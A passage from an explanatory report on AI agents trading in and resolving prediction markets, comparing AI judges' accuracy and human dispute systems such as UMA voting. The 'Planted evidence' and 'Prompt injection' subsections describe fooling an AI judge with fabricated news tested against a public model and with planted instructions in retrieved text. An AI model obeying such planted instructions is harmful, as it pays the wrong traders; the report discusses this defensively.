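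But the same paper cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can lead traders to do less research, so that prices reflect less about an asset's real value. If bots detect a trader's first orders and raise the price before she finishes buying, she gains less from her research and has less reason to do it next time.

Bots that supply liquidity don't always compete strongly. Colliard explains in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that self-taught pricing programs can't easily tell from noisy results whether a lower price would be profitable, so they stop experimenting too soon and settle on prices that cost investors more.

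Even capable agents may fail to combine what they know. In the main experiment of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, three AI traders each received private clues that together revealed the answer to a yes/no question. In the two easier versions, the typical market priced the correct answer at almost $1. The price reached $0.73 in a harder version, which required more reasoning about what the other traders knew, and stayed at $0.50 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. Neither messages between agents nor more rounds of trading significantly improved the results.

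A repeat in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave better results in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. In the hardest version, the stronger models made fewer confident mistakes and more often left the price near $0.50. This still helps anyone using the price, because a price near $0.50 is less misleading than a wrong one near $1.

The information a new bot brings therefore matters more than the number of bots. The paper also cites Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), who found that informed traders were a small minority in real prediction markets and that markets that included them made better forecasts. A single agent with a new source of weather data could improve a temperature market's forecasts, while another hundred copies of a model that already trades there would mostly add volume. An operator deciding whether to subsidise bots could pay them to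 trade in a random half of its new markets, then compare the accuracy of the two halves a day before each deadline.

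## AI deciding the outcome

Traders can bet against a distorted price only until the market resolves. Prediction markets now need a very large number of resolutions, and careful human checking is slow. According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), people had traded in 2.37 million Polymarket markets by 25 September 2026. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert to resolve 100 forecasting questions. Each took the expert an average of 13 minutes, even with AI help. At that speed, resolving 2.37 million markets would take one person more than 250 years of full-time work.

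Many markets can be settled without a person or AI deciding the outcome. *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*, from Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, describes a price feed that can settle whether Bitcoin is above $70,000 at 3 p.m. on Friday, with no period for objections. An AI judge is useful for the remaining markets, where somebody has to find evidence and compare it with the contract's wording.

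### From the contract to the payout

One contract let traders bet on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end. Under its rules, the outcome depended on when the website of the Office of Personnel Management, a federal agency, showed that the shutdown was over. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* recounts that President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its website until 13 November, so traders who had bet on 12 November lost.

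An AI judge would resolve this contract in five steps:

1. **Read the terms.** The AI has to notice that the outcome depends on the website and that the president's signature is irrelevant.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** It needs copies of the website from both days, because the live page shows only its current state.
3. **Judge.** It compares the evidence with the terms and answers 13 November.
4. **State a confidence.** It might report 95%. This is the model's own estimate, so the operator has to check on past cases how often the model is right when it reports 95%.
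5. **Settle or escalate.** If the confidence is above a threshold, software pays the winners. Otherwise it passes the case to a person.

*Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) describes a system of this kind that UMA has built, the Optimistic Truth Bot, or OOTruthBot. A "router" sorts questions into prices, sports and everything else. For prices and sports, the bot writes a short program that gets the answer directly from an exchange or a sports data service. For other questions, it uses Perplexity, an AI search service, and deletes every sentence from the response that doesn't cite a web page.

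An "overseer" then checks the answer. It rejects any answer for which Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome. The bot tries again with a hint about what went wrong. After four failures it marks the market "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts over. In July 2025 the bot still only published recommendations on social media, while people made the proposals.

The price check probably catches many mistakes, but it also gives traders some influence over the bot. Someone who kept the losing side's price above $0.85 could delay a correct answer but couldn't use this check to make the bot adopt a wrong one.

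### How often AI judges are right

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in volume. The model was right 89.3% of the time overall, including 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because news outlets cover heavily traded events unusually well and Chainlink didn't rule out that the model had learned some of the outcomes in training.

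In *UMA's AI Experiment*, UMA (2025) reported that its bot was right on about 78% of more than 3,000 markets. Accuracy rose to 95% after UMA excluded markets that resolved as "too early" or split the money equally. Accuracy was 99.3% on sports and asset prices but 72% on "mention" markets, which ask whether or how often someone will say a particular word. UMA attributes the gap between 78% and 95% to the bot's caution. A needless "too early" makes traders wait but doesn't lose them their stakes, so neither figure measures how often the bot would have paid the wrong side.

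#### Kota's comparison of judges

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The test used 1,189 yes/no questions from Kalshi markets that closed on or after 1 May 2025. For each question, a search service retrieved up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market resolved. DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and a small OpenAI model received the same sources, and each gave an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. The OpenAI model is named as GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its results tables.

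| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering NO | 59.0% |
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Majority of the three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.1% |

The best method answered 12 more of the 1,189 questions correctly than the best single model did. Kota calls the improvement significant but reports no test of that comparison. Accuracy differed far more between subjects than between methods. The next table shows the confidence-weighted vote's results on every subject with at least 20 questions.

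| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| World events | 29 | 86.2% |
| Mentions | 52 | 80.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 70.4% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

The low score on crypto reflects the quality of the search results more than the models' judgment. A web search for Bitcoin's price on a certain day may return forecasts, commentary and prices from other days, whereas a price service returns that day's price. UMA's bot queried such services directly and was almost always right on asset prices.

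#### Questions written for an AI to resolve

Bosse and colleagues got better results with AI agents that wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web separately, and if they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. The system made four errors in the 100 cases that the human expert checked. Two were wrong yes/no answers, and two were questions it should have cancelled because the necessary data didn't exist. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

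Part of the improvement over Kota's results probably comes from better models that could run their own searches. But Bosse and colleagues also discarded every question that an AI reviewer wasn't "very certainly" able to resolve. An operator who chooses questions this way can expect far fewer errors than one who asks an AI to resolve whatever people want to bet on.

#### Disputed markets

Ordinary questions don't show how an AI would handle a case that traders are already arguing about. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected all 140,582 events available from Polymarket in late October 2025. Users had disputed 558 of them, and 259 of these had been resolved. Five models with web search each judged every resolved dispute three times, and Wen and colleagues compared each model's majority answer with the official outcome.

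| Model | Agreed with the official outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Despite the best result on disputed cases, there are three reasons to doubt that an AI could settle nine out of ten hard ones. UMA says that more than 80% of disputes arise because someone proposed an outcome too early, and many of those cases become easy once the event is over. Wen and colleagues also don't say how often the official answer was NO, so we can't tell how well a model would have done by always answering NO. Their prompt told the models to use only information from before the official decision, but a model with web search might still have found a later page that reported the result.

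The official outcome can also be wrong, so a model that agrees with it is not necessarily right. UMA's token holders ruled that Zelenskyy had not worn a suit, though several news outlets had described his outfit as one. A model scored against that ruling would have lost a point for siding with the news outlets.

### Where the errors cluster

Kota describes four wrong answers in detail, all of them cases where the models answered NO and the correct answer was YES. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. The search returned ten articles that listed hosts but didn't mention him, and all three models concluded that he hadn't hosted. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. The search found only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of actual prices as evidence that the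 index had never reached that level.

In a third case, the sources implied that Congress would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, above the question's threshold of $800 billion. The models answered NO because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The last question was whether the word "star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model decided that the question was about a performer named Star, and the other two said the word did not appear in the lyrics, which they may not have read in full.

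Four hand-picked examples can't establish a general bias towards NO, but they fit Bosse and colleagues' finding that AI judges struggle to verify that something did not happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, a search would certainly find reports of it. If the US Treasury had added five Venezuelan names to its sanctions list, there might be no article about it, and the judge would have to search the list itself. The Gemini agents didn't do this and got the question wrong. More generally, the AI tools Bosse and colleagues have used have trouble with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF files.

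Models also make mistakes about time. Chainlink's system had difficulty with questions that require counting events within a period, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Rewriting the question with explicit dates improved its accuracy.

Kota's models had to answer YES or NO even if their sources contained nothing relevant. A third option, "not enough evidence", would be very easy to add and might have turned some of these errors into requests for help.

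### Why more judges may not help

Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Adding two equally accurate judges and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the judges' errors are independent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%, even though the operator pays for two more judges.

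Kota's three models were much closer to the second case. If their errors were independent, three models that are each right about 82% of the time should produce a correct majority about 91% of the time, but the majority was right only 82.9% of the time. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The majority was wrong 203 times, and 114 of those votes were unanimous. Ten copies of one model are worth little more than one forecaster in a market for the same reason, but these models came from three companies. They shared their sources, so when the search missed the crucial article, all of them missed it.

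Using different prompts and models helps somewhat. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while a third with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. All five cancellations came from the Claude tiebreaker, which was more careful about whether a source met the terms. But the tiebreaker ran only when the Gemini agents disagreed, so it couldn't correct an error that all three Gemini agents shared. An operator might do better to give each judge a different search service than to add a fourth judge that reads the same pages.

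#### Letting the judges debate

In a second experiment, Kota had the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider their answers. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, which Kota blames on confident but mistaken models persuading the others. The numbers don't support this explanation, because only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The models were right only about 75% or 76% of the time even before they saw one another's answers. Kota says they had followed the same procedure as in the first experiment up to that point, but something else must have differed between the two runs. The results show no benefit from the debate and little evidence of harm.

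### Sending hard cases to people

AI judges that make too many errors to settle every market may still be useful if they can identify the cases they are likely to get wrong. Suppose an operator has 10,000 cases and its AI would get 1,500 of them wrong. The operator sends the 2,000 least certain cases to human reviewers. If those cases contain two-thirds of the errors and the reviewers correct them all, 500 errors remain, all among the 8,000 cases that the AI settled alone.

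This depends on the AI being less certain about the cases it gets wrong. If the operator picked 2,000 cases at random, they would contain only about 300 of the errors, and about 1,200 would remain. The reviewers also have to be reliable. If they got 5% of their 2,000 cases wrong, those 100 errors would bring the total to 600.

These assumptions can be checked against Kota's results. The table groups the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

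| | Questions | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed, high confidence | 563 | 12 | 97.9% |
| Models agreed, lower confidence | 415 | 102 | 75.4% |
| Models disagreed | 211 | 89 | 57.8% |

If people had reviewed only the questions on which the models disagreed, they would have reviewed 18% of the questions and caught 44% of the errors. In the hypothetical example, a catch rate of 44% would leave 840 errors instead of 500. Adding the low-confidence questions would have caught 94% of the errors, but people would have had to review more than half of the questions. Kota chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions on which the method was tested, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

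The wording of a contract doesn't show in advance which cases will need a person. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would lead to a dispute. The best model was right 57.0% of the time and the worst 40.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### How much a human check is worth

An operator should also consider how much money depends on the answer. At $30 an hour, a 13-minute human review costs $6.50. Kota, citing UMA, puts the cost of UMA's bot at roughly $0.005 per case, although UMA's own description of the design gives no cost. On these figures, a person costs about 1,300 times as much as the bot.

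This difference is unimportant for most markets. Suppose a review reduces the chance of a wrong payout from 5% to 2%. The review is worth more than $6.50 to the rightful winners if the payout exceeds about $217, because 3% of $217 is $6.50. For a market that pays out $5 million, reducing the risk of error from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $25,000. Markets with larger payouts should therefore be escalated at a lower risk of error. Full automation makes the most sense for very small markets, which nobody could afford to resolve by hand.

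### Fixing the judge before trading opens

a16z crypto has published a proposal for AI judges that nobody can change once people have placed bets. Its author is Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University who also advises technology companies and blockchain projects. Whoever creates a market would specify the exact version of the model, the exact prompt and the sources the model may use, and record all of this on a blockchain. Both the model and the prompt would therefore be fixed before trading opens. Traders could inspect them and stay away if they didn't like them. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

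Hall argues that an AI judge would have no money at stake and would be harder to manipulate than a web page or a committee. He accepts that models make mistakes but thinks predictable ones are tolerable, because traders can account for them when deciding what to pay. He recommends starting with low-stakes contracts. People would still choose which models to trust and decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer, but he doesn't say who could overrule the model or how quickly.

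By contrast, UMA argues in *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) that AI should propose outcomes, but people should always be able to challenge them and make the final decision. UMA has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on its human voters. It also has reason to be cautious about AI, since its first attempt at an AI proposer was right only about 60% of the time.

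Hall's argument from predictability is weaker than it looks. In Wen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3.1's answer changed between runs in 12% of disputed cases, and GPT-4o's in 36%, so traders who knew the model and the prompt still could not always have predicted the outcome. An operator could reduce this variation by committing in advance to run the judge several times and take the majority answer. But professional traders would still know much more than occasional bettors about how a model tends to decide, and would profit from the difference.

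#### Planted evidence

Locking the model doesn't stop people from tampering with the evidence it uses. Hall describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. An AI judge that relied on the same map would have made the same mistake.

Trying to fool an AI judge can be profitable even if the attempt usually fails. Suppose an event did not happen and YES contracts sell for $0.03. An attacker buys 50,000 of them for $1,500 and spends $2,000 on fake local news stories. If the AI resolves the market YES, he receives $50,000, so he profits on average if the trick works more than 7% of the time.

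If the model and prompt are public, an attacker can run the same judge himself, try hundreds of versions of the fake story and publish the one that works best. Nobody can test stories like this on a human committee. The operator could list several approved judges in the contract and pick one at random after the deadline, but Kota's results suggest that a story that fools one model may well fool the others.

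Hall proposes requiring several independent sources, which makes an attack more expensive but the terms less precise, because somebody has to decide what happens if the sources conflict. Nobody has yet measured how well any of this works. Kota didn't test planted evidence, but suggests that a fake source might convince only two of three models, and the disagreement would then alert a person.

#### Prompt injection

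An AI judge, like a trading agent, may obey a planted instruction, such as one to resolve the market YES. *The Deception Delta* (2026) cites research showing that instructions hidden in retrieved text took control of real applications, and that separating instructions from data made models more resistant. One way to separate them is to have a model copy out relevant quotations and dates, use ordinary software to confirm that they appear on the page, and show the judge only those. A quotation could still contain a planted instruction.

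A locked AI judge is more vulnerable to manipulation than one its operator can repair. If someone discovers a phrase in March that reliably tricks the model, and the contract runs until December, the weakness stays open for nine months and everyone can read about it. The operator could avoid this by reserving the right to suspend automatic payment and have people decide the case, but traders would then lose the guarantee that the proposal was meant to give them.

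#### Retired models

Recording a model's name on a blockchain doesn't keep the model running. A contract opened in 2026 on the 2028 US presidential election needs a judge that still works more than two years later, and AI companies regularly withdraw old versions. Hall doesn't discuss this problem. If the company has shut down the model, the market has no judge, and choosing a new one would change the rules after people have bet.

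The market's creator could instead choose an open model, whose files anyone can download and store. The blockchain would hold a digital fingerprint of the files so everyone could confirm they were using the right ones. This keeps the model available, though the search service it relies on may still change or close. Attackers can also practice on an open model in private, without limit. Whichever model the creator picks, the contract should name a fallback, such as a second model, a human panel or a refund at a stated price.

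#### Unforeseen wording

Events often raise questions that nobody thought of when writing the contract. Polymarket can issue clarifications, which its documentation says can't change the "fundamental intent" of a question, but traders often disagree about what the intent was. *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World*, a critical blog post, describes a market on whether Trump would say "Iran" at events with Chinese president Xi Jinping in May 2026. He said it, on several live broadcasts according to the post. UMA's voters were already voting YES when Polymarket issued a clarification about which footage counted as live.

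A locked AI judge would have prevented that intervention, but it would also have prevented a useful one. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders argued over whether the market should follow official information or the consensus of credible reporting. An AI would have picked one without any authority to say which the contract's writer had meant. For traders, knowing in advance that nobody will step in is both an advantage and a disadvantage. A better solution is to let the judge declare the terms unclear and to state in the contract what happens next.

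### AI and human judges compared

AI judges save only limited time. An undisputed resolution on Polymarket takes about two hours after someone proposes an outcome, and a disputed one takes four to six days. Most of the two hours is time for other people to object, so a faster proposer wouldn't shorten it. An operator could pay out within minutes by removing the objection period, but would lose its best chance to catch the AI's mistakes. An AI isn't always the fastest proposer either, because, as UMA points out, a fan in the stadium can report the final score before the data service does.

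AI rulings could save the most time in disputes, where they could replace several days of voting. But disputes are also where there is the least evidence that AI rulings are right.

AI judges aren't reliably consistent. In Kota's test, 486 markets appeared twice with different questions, such as whether one company or another would go public. In 67 of these pairs, the three models together got one question right and the other wrong. Traders could exploit such errors by betting that related contracts will resolve inconsistently. Nobody has put the same cases to human judges several times, so it isn't known whether people would be more consistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-4o search preview gave the same answer all three times in 86.1% of disputed cases, yet it agreed with the official outcome less often than any other model.

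The strongest argument for AI judges is that they can't own the contracts they rule on, whereas human judges on Polymarket often do. A Wall Street Journal analysis, published in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

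Replacing the voters with an AI would move this problem to the people who choose the model, write the prompt and run the computer. Bribing one of them might be cheaper than bribing a majority of voters. But if the operator publishes the model, prompt and evidence, outsiders can at least check the AI's ruling by running it again on the same evidence. If 19 of 20 runs returned NO and the operator had paid YES, traders who bet on NO would have good grounds for a complaint.

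## Disputed outcomes and who has the last word

A trader with good grounds for a complaint still needs somebody who can overturn the ruling. Most operators, including Kalshi, settle disputes themselves, according to Mint. Polymarket leaves them to the holders of UMA's token. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a vote. But by May 2026 traders had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets that year, more than in all of 2025.

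### How a Polymarket dispute works

Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If the proposal is wrong or premature, the proposer loses the bond.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A challenge opens a second round with a new proposal. If nobody challenges that one, it stands.
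4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. For 24 to 48 hours, people can post evidence and arguments on UMA's Discord chat server.
5. Token holders vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24.
6. Each winning contract can be exchanged for $1, and the losing ones become worthless.

A dispute that goes to a vote takes four to six days in all. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the software connecting UMA to Polymarket's new trading system, the token holders still rule on the first challenged proposal, but the second round, not their ruling, determines the market's outcome.

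Most Polymarket markets accept proposed outcomes only from approved addresses, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket says that anyone can propose one. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, runs the list and can change these conditions. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) counted 177 approved addresses and reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. A different mix of markets that month may explain part of the fall.

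None of these roles requires a human. UMA's *FAQs* encourages people to write bots that propose, challenge and vote, so AI systems could already be helping to decide disputes by voting with their owners' tokens.

#### Who can afford a challenge

A successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375. A challenger without allies who wants a vote must challenge twice, risking $1,500 to win $750. With no other money at stake, this is profitable only if the challenger is right at least two-thirds of the time.

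A trader whose contracts would pay $200 if she won the dispute needs a 61% chance of winning for disputing to be worthwhile. A trader with $10,000 at stake needs only a 12% chance. The fixed bond therefore discourages a trader with a good case and a small stake more than one with a weak case and a large stake.

#### What counts as a decision

Token holders must stake their tokens, or lock them up with UMA, before they can vote. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins only if holders of 65% of all staked tokens vote for it and at least 5 million tokens are voted in total. Otherwise the question moves to the next 48-hour round, and after four such moves voters can delete it. Holders of slightly more than 35% of the staked tokens can therefore block any decision. OpenZeppelin notes that the new software does not limit how long a market can remain unresolved.

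UMA takes 0.1% of the stake of anyone who votes for a losing answer or doesn't vote, and shares it among those who voted for the winning answer. This rewards voters for agreeing with the majority. UMA expects the rule to produce true answers, because voters who can't see one another's votes should all settle on the most obvious answer.

### When an attack pays

UMA's older documentation accepts that anyone can corrupt such a system at some price. An attack makes financial sense if

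expected gain on contracts > cost of acquiring votes + expected penalties + expected fall in the value of the attacker's tokens.

An attacker's cost of acquiring votes includes bribes, fees and any rise in the token's price caused by his own buying. It doesn't include the full price of the tokens, because he can sell them afterwards.

Take a hypothetical case in which honest voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each. The attacker's tokens add to the total stake, so to reach 65% he needs A tokens, where

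A / (20 million + A) = 0.65.

This gives about 37.1 million tokens. He loses $2 million by driving up the price as he buys. After the false ruling, the token falls 30% before he can sell, which costs him another $11.1 million. He pays no penalty, because he voted for the winning answer.

His total cost is $13.1 million. If he holds 16 million YES contracts that cost $0.10 each, a false YES earns him $14.4 million, leaving a profit of about $1.3 million. If the token falls 50% instead, he loses about $6.2 million.

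UMA argues that the fall in its token's price would be large enough to deter an attacker, since stakers can't withdraw their tokens for a week. It also says he would need 65% of all UMA tokens. But its voting rule requires only 65% of the staked tokens, so an attack becomes cheaper when fewer holders stake.

#### Bribes

Bribery could cost far less than buying tokens. In this example, 65% of the honest voters' stake is 13 million tokens, and the total penalty for voting wrongly with all of them is $13,000. An attacker could promise to reimburse anyone who votes for the false answer and loses. If enough voters accept, the false answer wins, the honest voters who refused pay the penalty, and the attacker has no losses to reimburse.

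UMA's older documentation acknowledges that small bribes could defeat its economic guarantee. Voters who took the bribe would still own tokens that might collapse in value, but each could reason that a single vote wouldn't change the result.

#### Doubtful cases

The protection is weakest when the right answer is unclear. A trader with 5 million of the 20 million staked tokens needs the holders of another 8 million, or 53% of the rest, to vote with him. If the contract's wording is vague, about half of the other voters may agree with him anyway. The token's price may hardly move, since the ruling will look defensible.

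A trader who votes for the outcome he has bet on may not think of himself as an attacker. If he owns 500,000 YES contracts and his votes raise the chance of a YES ruling from 30% to 50%, he gains $100,000 on average. If he ends up on the losing side, he pays a $5,000 penalty.

UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that 98.6% of requests to its oracle settle without a dispute, and treats this as evidence that honesty is profitable. But most requests are easy to resolve, and a sensible attacker would target one of the few that aren't.

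### Three disputes

#### Venezuela's presidential election

Polymarket's contracts on Venezuela's election of 28 July 2024 named official information from the country as the "primary resolution source", but said that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with 51.2% of the vote, and his price on Polymarket rose to 95%, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. A dispute followed, and on 5 August Maduro was trading at 57%, so traders were still divided about how the judges would read the terms. The next day the market resolved in favour of Edmundo González, the opposition candidate, with $6.15 million bet.

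*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, an essay written during the dispute, calls the official result almost certainly fake but argues that the word "primary" in the market's terms favoured Maduro. González's backers could reply that the terms allowed credible reporting to settle the question. Someone who correctly predicted both the fraud and the official announcement could have bought Maduro contracts and lost their whole stake.

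A market on Manifold, another prediction site, had clearer wording. It would resolve to whichever candidate the electoral council declared the winner. That rule might have paid out on a fraudulent count, but traders would have known what they were betting on.

#### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025 traders bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of YES rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that the market resolved YES although the two countries had announced no official agreement. Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet* says the rules required official confirmation from both governments. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket admitted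 that the result had gone against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

Many users blamed one large token holder, who reportedly cast 5 million votes through several accounts. Coinlive says this was 25% of the vote and effectively controlled the result. Under a 65% rule, however, voters with at least another 40% must also have chosen YES. They may have thought YES was right, or expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. A large vote also doesn't prove that the voter had bet on the outcome.

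#### Zelenskyy's suit

According to Omelchenko in *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, the suit contract would pay YES holders if Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared in a suit in a photograph or video between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The outcome would depend on a "consensus of credible reporting". On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in what the technology news site 404 Media describes as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt.

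Somebody challenged the first proposed outcome, which was YES. Bankless, a crypto news site, explains that an identical contract for May had resolved NO after Zelenskyy wore a similar outfit. In the final vote, NO received 93.25% and YES 5.44%. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* puts the total trading volume at $242 million.

The objection is that several major news outlets had called the outfit a suit, and the contract told the judges to follow credible reporting. Voters who preferred NO could say they were being consistent with the May decision. The size of the majority is weak evidence of what voters sincerely believed, because anyone who thought the outfit was a suit but expected others to follow the earlier ruling would have lost money by voting YES.

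### Unclear terms and interested judges

These disputes combine two problems, judges who hold bets and unclear contracts, and AI helps with them in different ways. In the Venezuelan case, even a judge with no bets would have had to choose between the official result and the press. Before trading opened, an AI could have pointed out that the two sources might disagree and asked which should take priority. Wen and colleagues found that models are poor at predicting which contracts will end in a dispute, but a model might still catch an obvious contradiction like this one.

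Vague contract terms still cause large disputes. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck because traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace the contract required (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

Some judges have a financial interest in the disputes they decide, a separate problem that an AI judge would avoid. UMA.rocks, a service that lets UMA token holders hand their votes to a committee, accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes. In April 2026 it dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations of past market manipulation. He denied manipulating markets but acknowledged that he routinely bet on contracts whose disputes he was voting on. UMA's voting power is also concentrated in a few large wallets, with the ten largest casting more than half of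 the votes in most disputes, according to Mint.

Scout argued that this made him a better judge, since voters with no money at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. He has a point about effort, because most votes earn too little to justify hours of reading. But an operator could pay people who have no bets on the market to do the research. For the suit market, $5,000 of research would have been about 0.002% of the trading volume.

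The problems of vague contract terms and voters with bets on the outcome make each other worse. When the terms are vague, a voter can back his own bet against the evidence and claim that he was interpreting the contract, whereas the same vote would look dishonest if the terms were clear.

### Four possible final authorities

| Final authority | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token holders | No single company decides | Voters can bet on the outcome, and large holders dominate |
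| Operator's staff | They know what the terms were meant to say | They judge their own wording and may favour valuable customers |
| Independent human panel | The operator can ban members from trading and require written reasons | Someone has to choose and pay the members |
| AI | It owns no contracts, and outsiders may be able to rerun it | It can misread evidence and has no special authority over unclear terms |

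Polymarket's own staff decided disputes until early 2022, when the company settled a case with the CFTC and gave the job to UMA. Mint explains that relying on UMA's scattered token holders strengthened Polymarket's claim to be outside US regulation, so the reasons for the choice were partly legal. Polymarket's terms of use now say that it isn't responsible for disputes over how its contracts resolve. Nic Carter, a founding partner of the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, thinks it should be responsible.

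In practice, Polymarket can still make the final decision, and it has occasionally overruled UMA's voters. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency power that lets approved accounts resolve certain groups of markets. OpenZeppelin also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can set the result in the new system.

Polymarket's power to override the token holders' vote could protect traders from a corrupt result, and it discourages attacks because an attacker can't be sure of being paid. It also means the token holders' decision is final only if Polymarket lets it stand. An override limited to published grounds, such as proven bribery, would be easier to defend than a general power to change results the company dislikes.

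Polymarket may also find it easier to replace the token holders. Its new system can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). An AI judge could presumably be one of these sources, with appeals going to an existing authority.

An independent panel would suit that role, provided its members can't trade on Polymarket and don't lose their seats for ruling against the company. A panel that the operator picks for each case would offer much less protection. Operators could share a standing panel and draw members at random, which would spread the cost and make it harder to bribe the right people in advance.

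### AI first or human first

An operator could let an AI rule on every dispute and allow the losers to appeal to people, or it could have people decide every dispute with advice from an AI. Which works better depends heavily on how many of the AI's wrong rulings the losers appeal.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, the AI would get 100 wrong. That is roughly the error rate of the best model in Wen and colleagues' test, if the official outcomes were right. A human review costs $600, takes three days and gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Under the AI-first system, losers have one day to appeal, and they appeal 80 of the 100 wrong rulings and 120 of the 900 correct ones.

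| | AI first, human appeal | Human decision, AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total cost of reviews | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Average wait | 1.6 days | 3 days |
| Wrong final decisions | 30 | 50 |

The AI-first system leaves 20 wrong rulings that nobody appealed and adds ten human mistakes, for a total of 30 wrong decisions. It looks better on every measure, but appealed cases are likely to be harder than average, and if people got 15% of them wrong, the two systems would make the same number of errors. If losers appealed only 40 of the AI's 100 wrong rulings, the AI-first system would end with 68 wrong decisions, even if people got only 5% of appeals wrong.

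People may also defer to the AI under either system. The reviewer could reduce this risk by writing a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer. The AI could still collect quotations and put events in order at the start, without recommending an outcome.

#### Who pays

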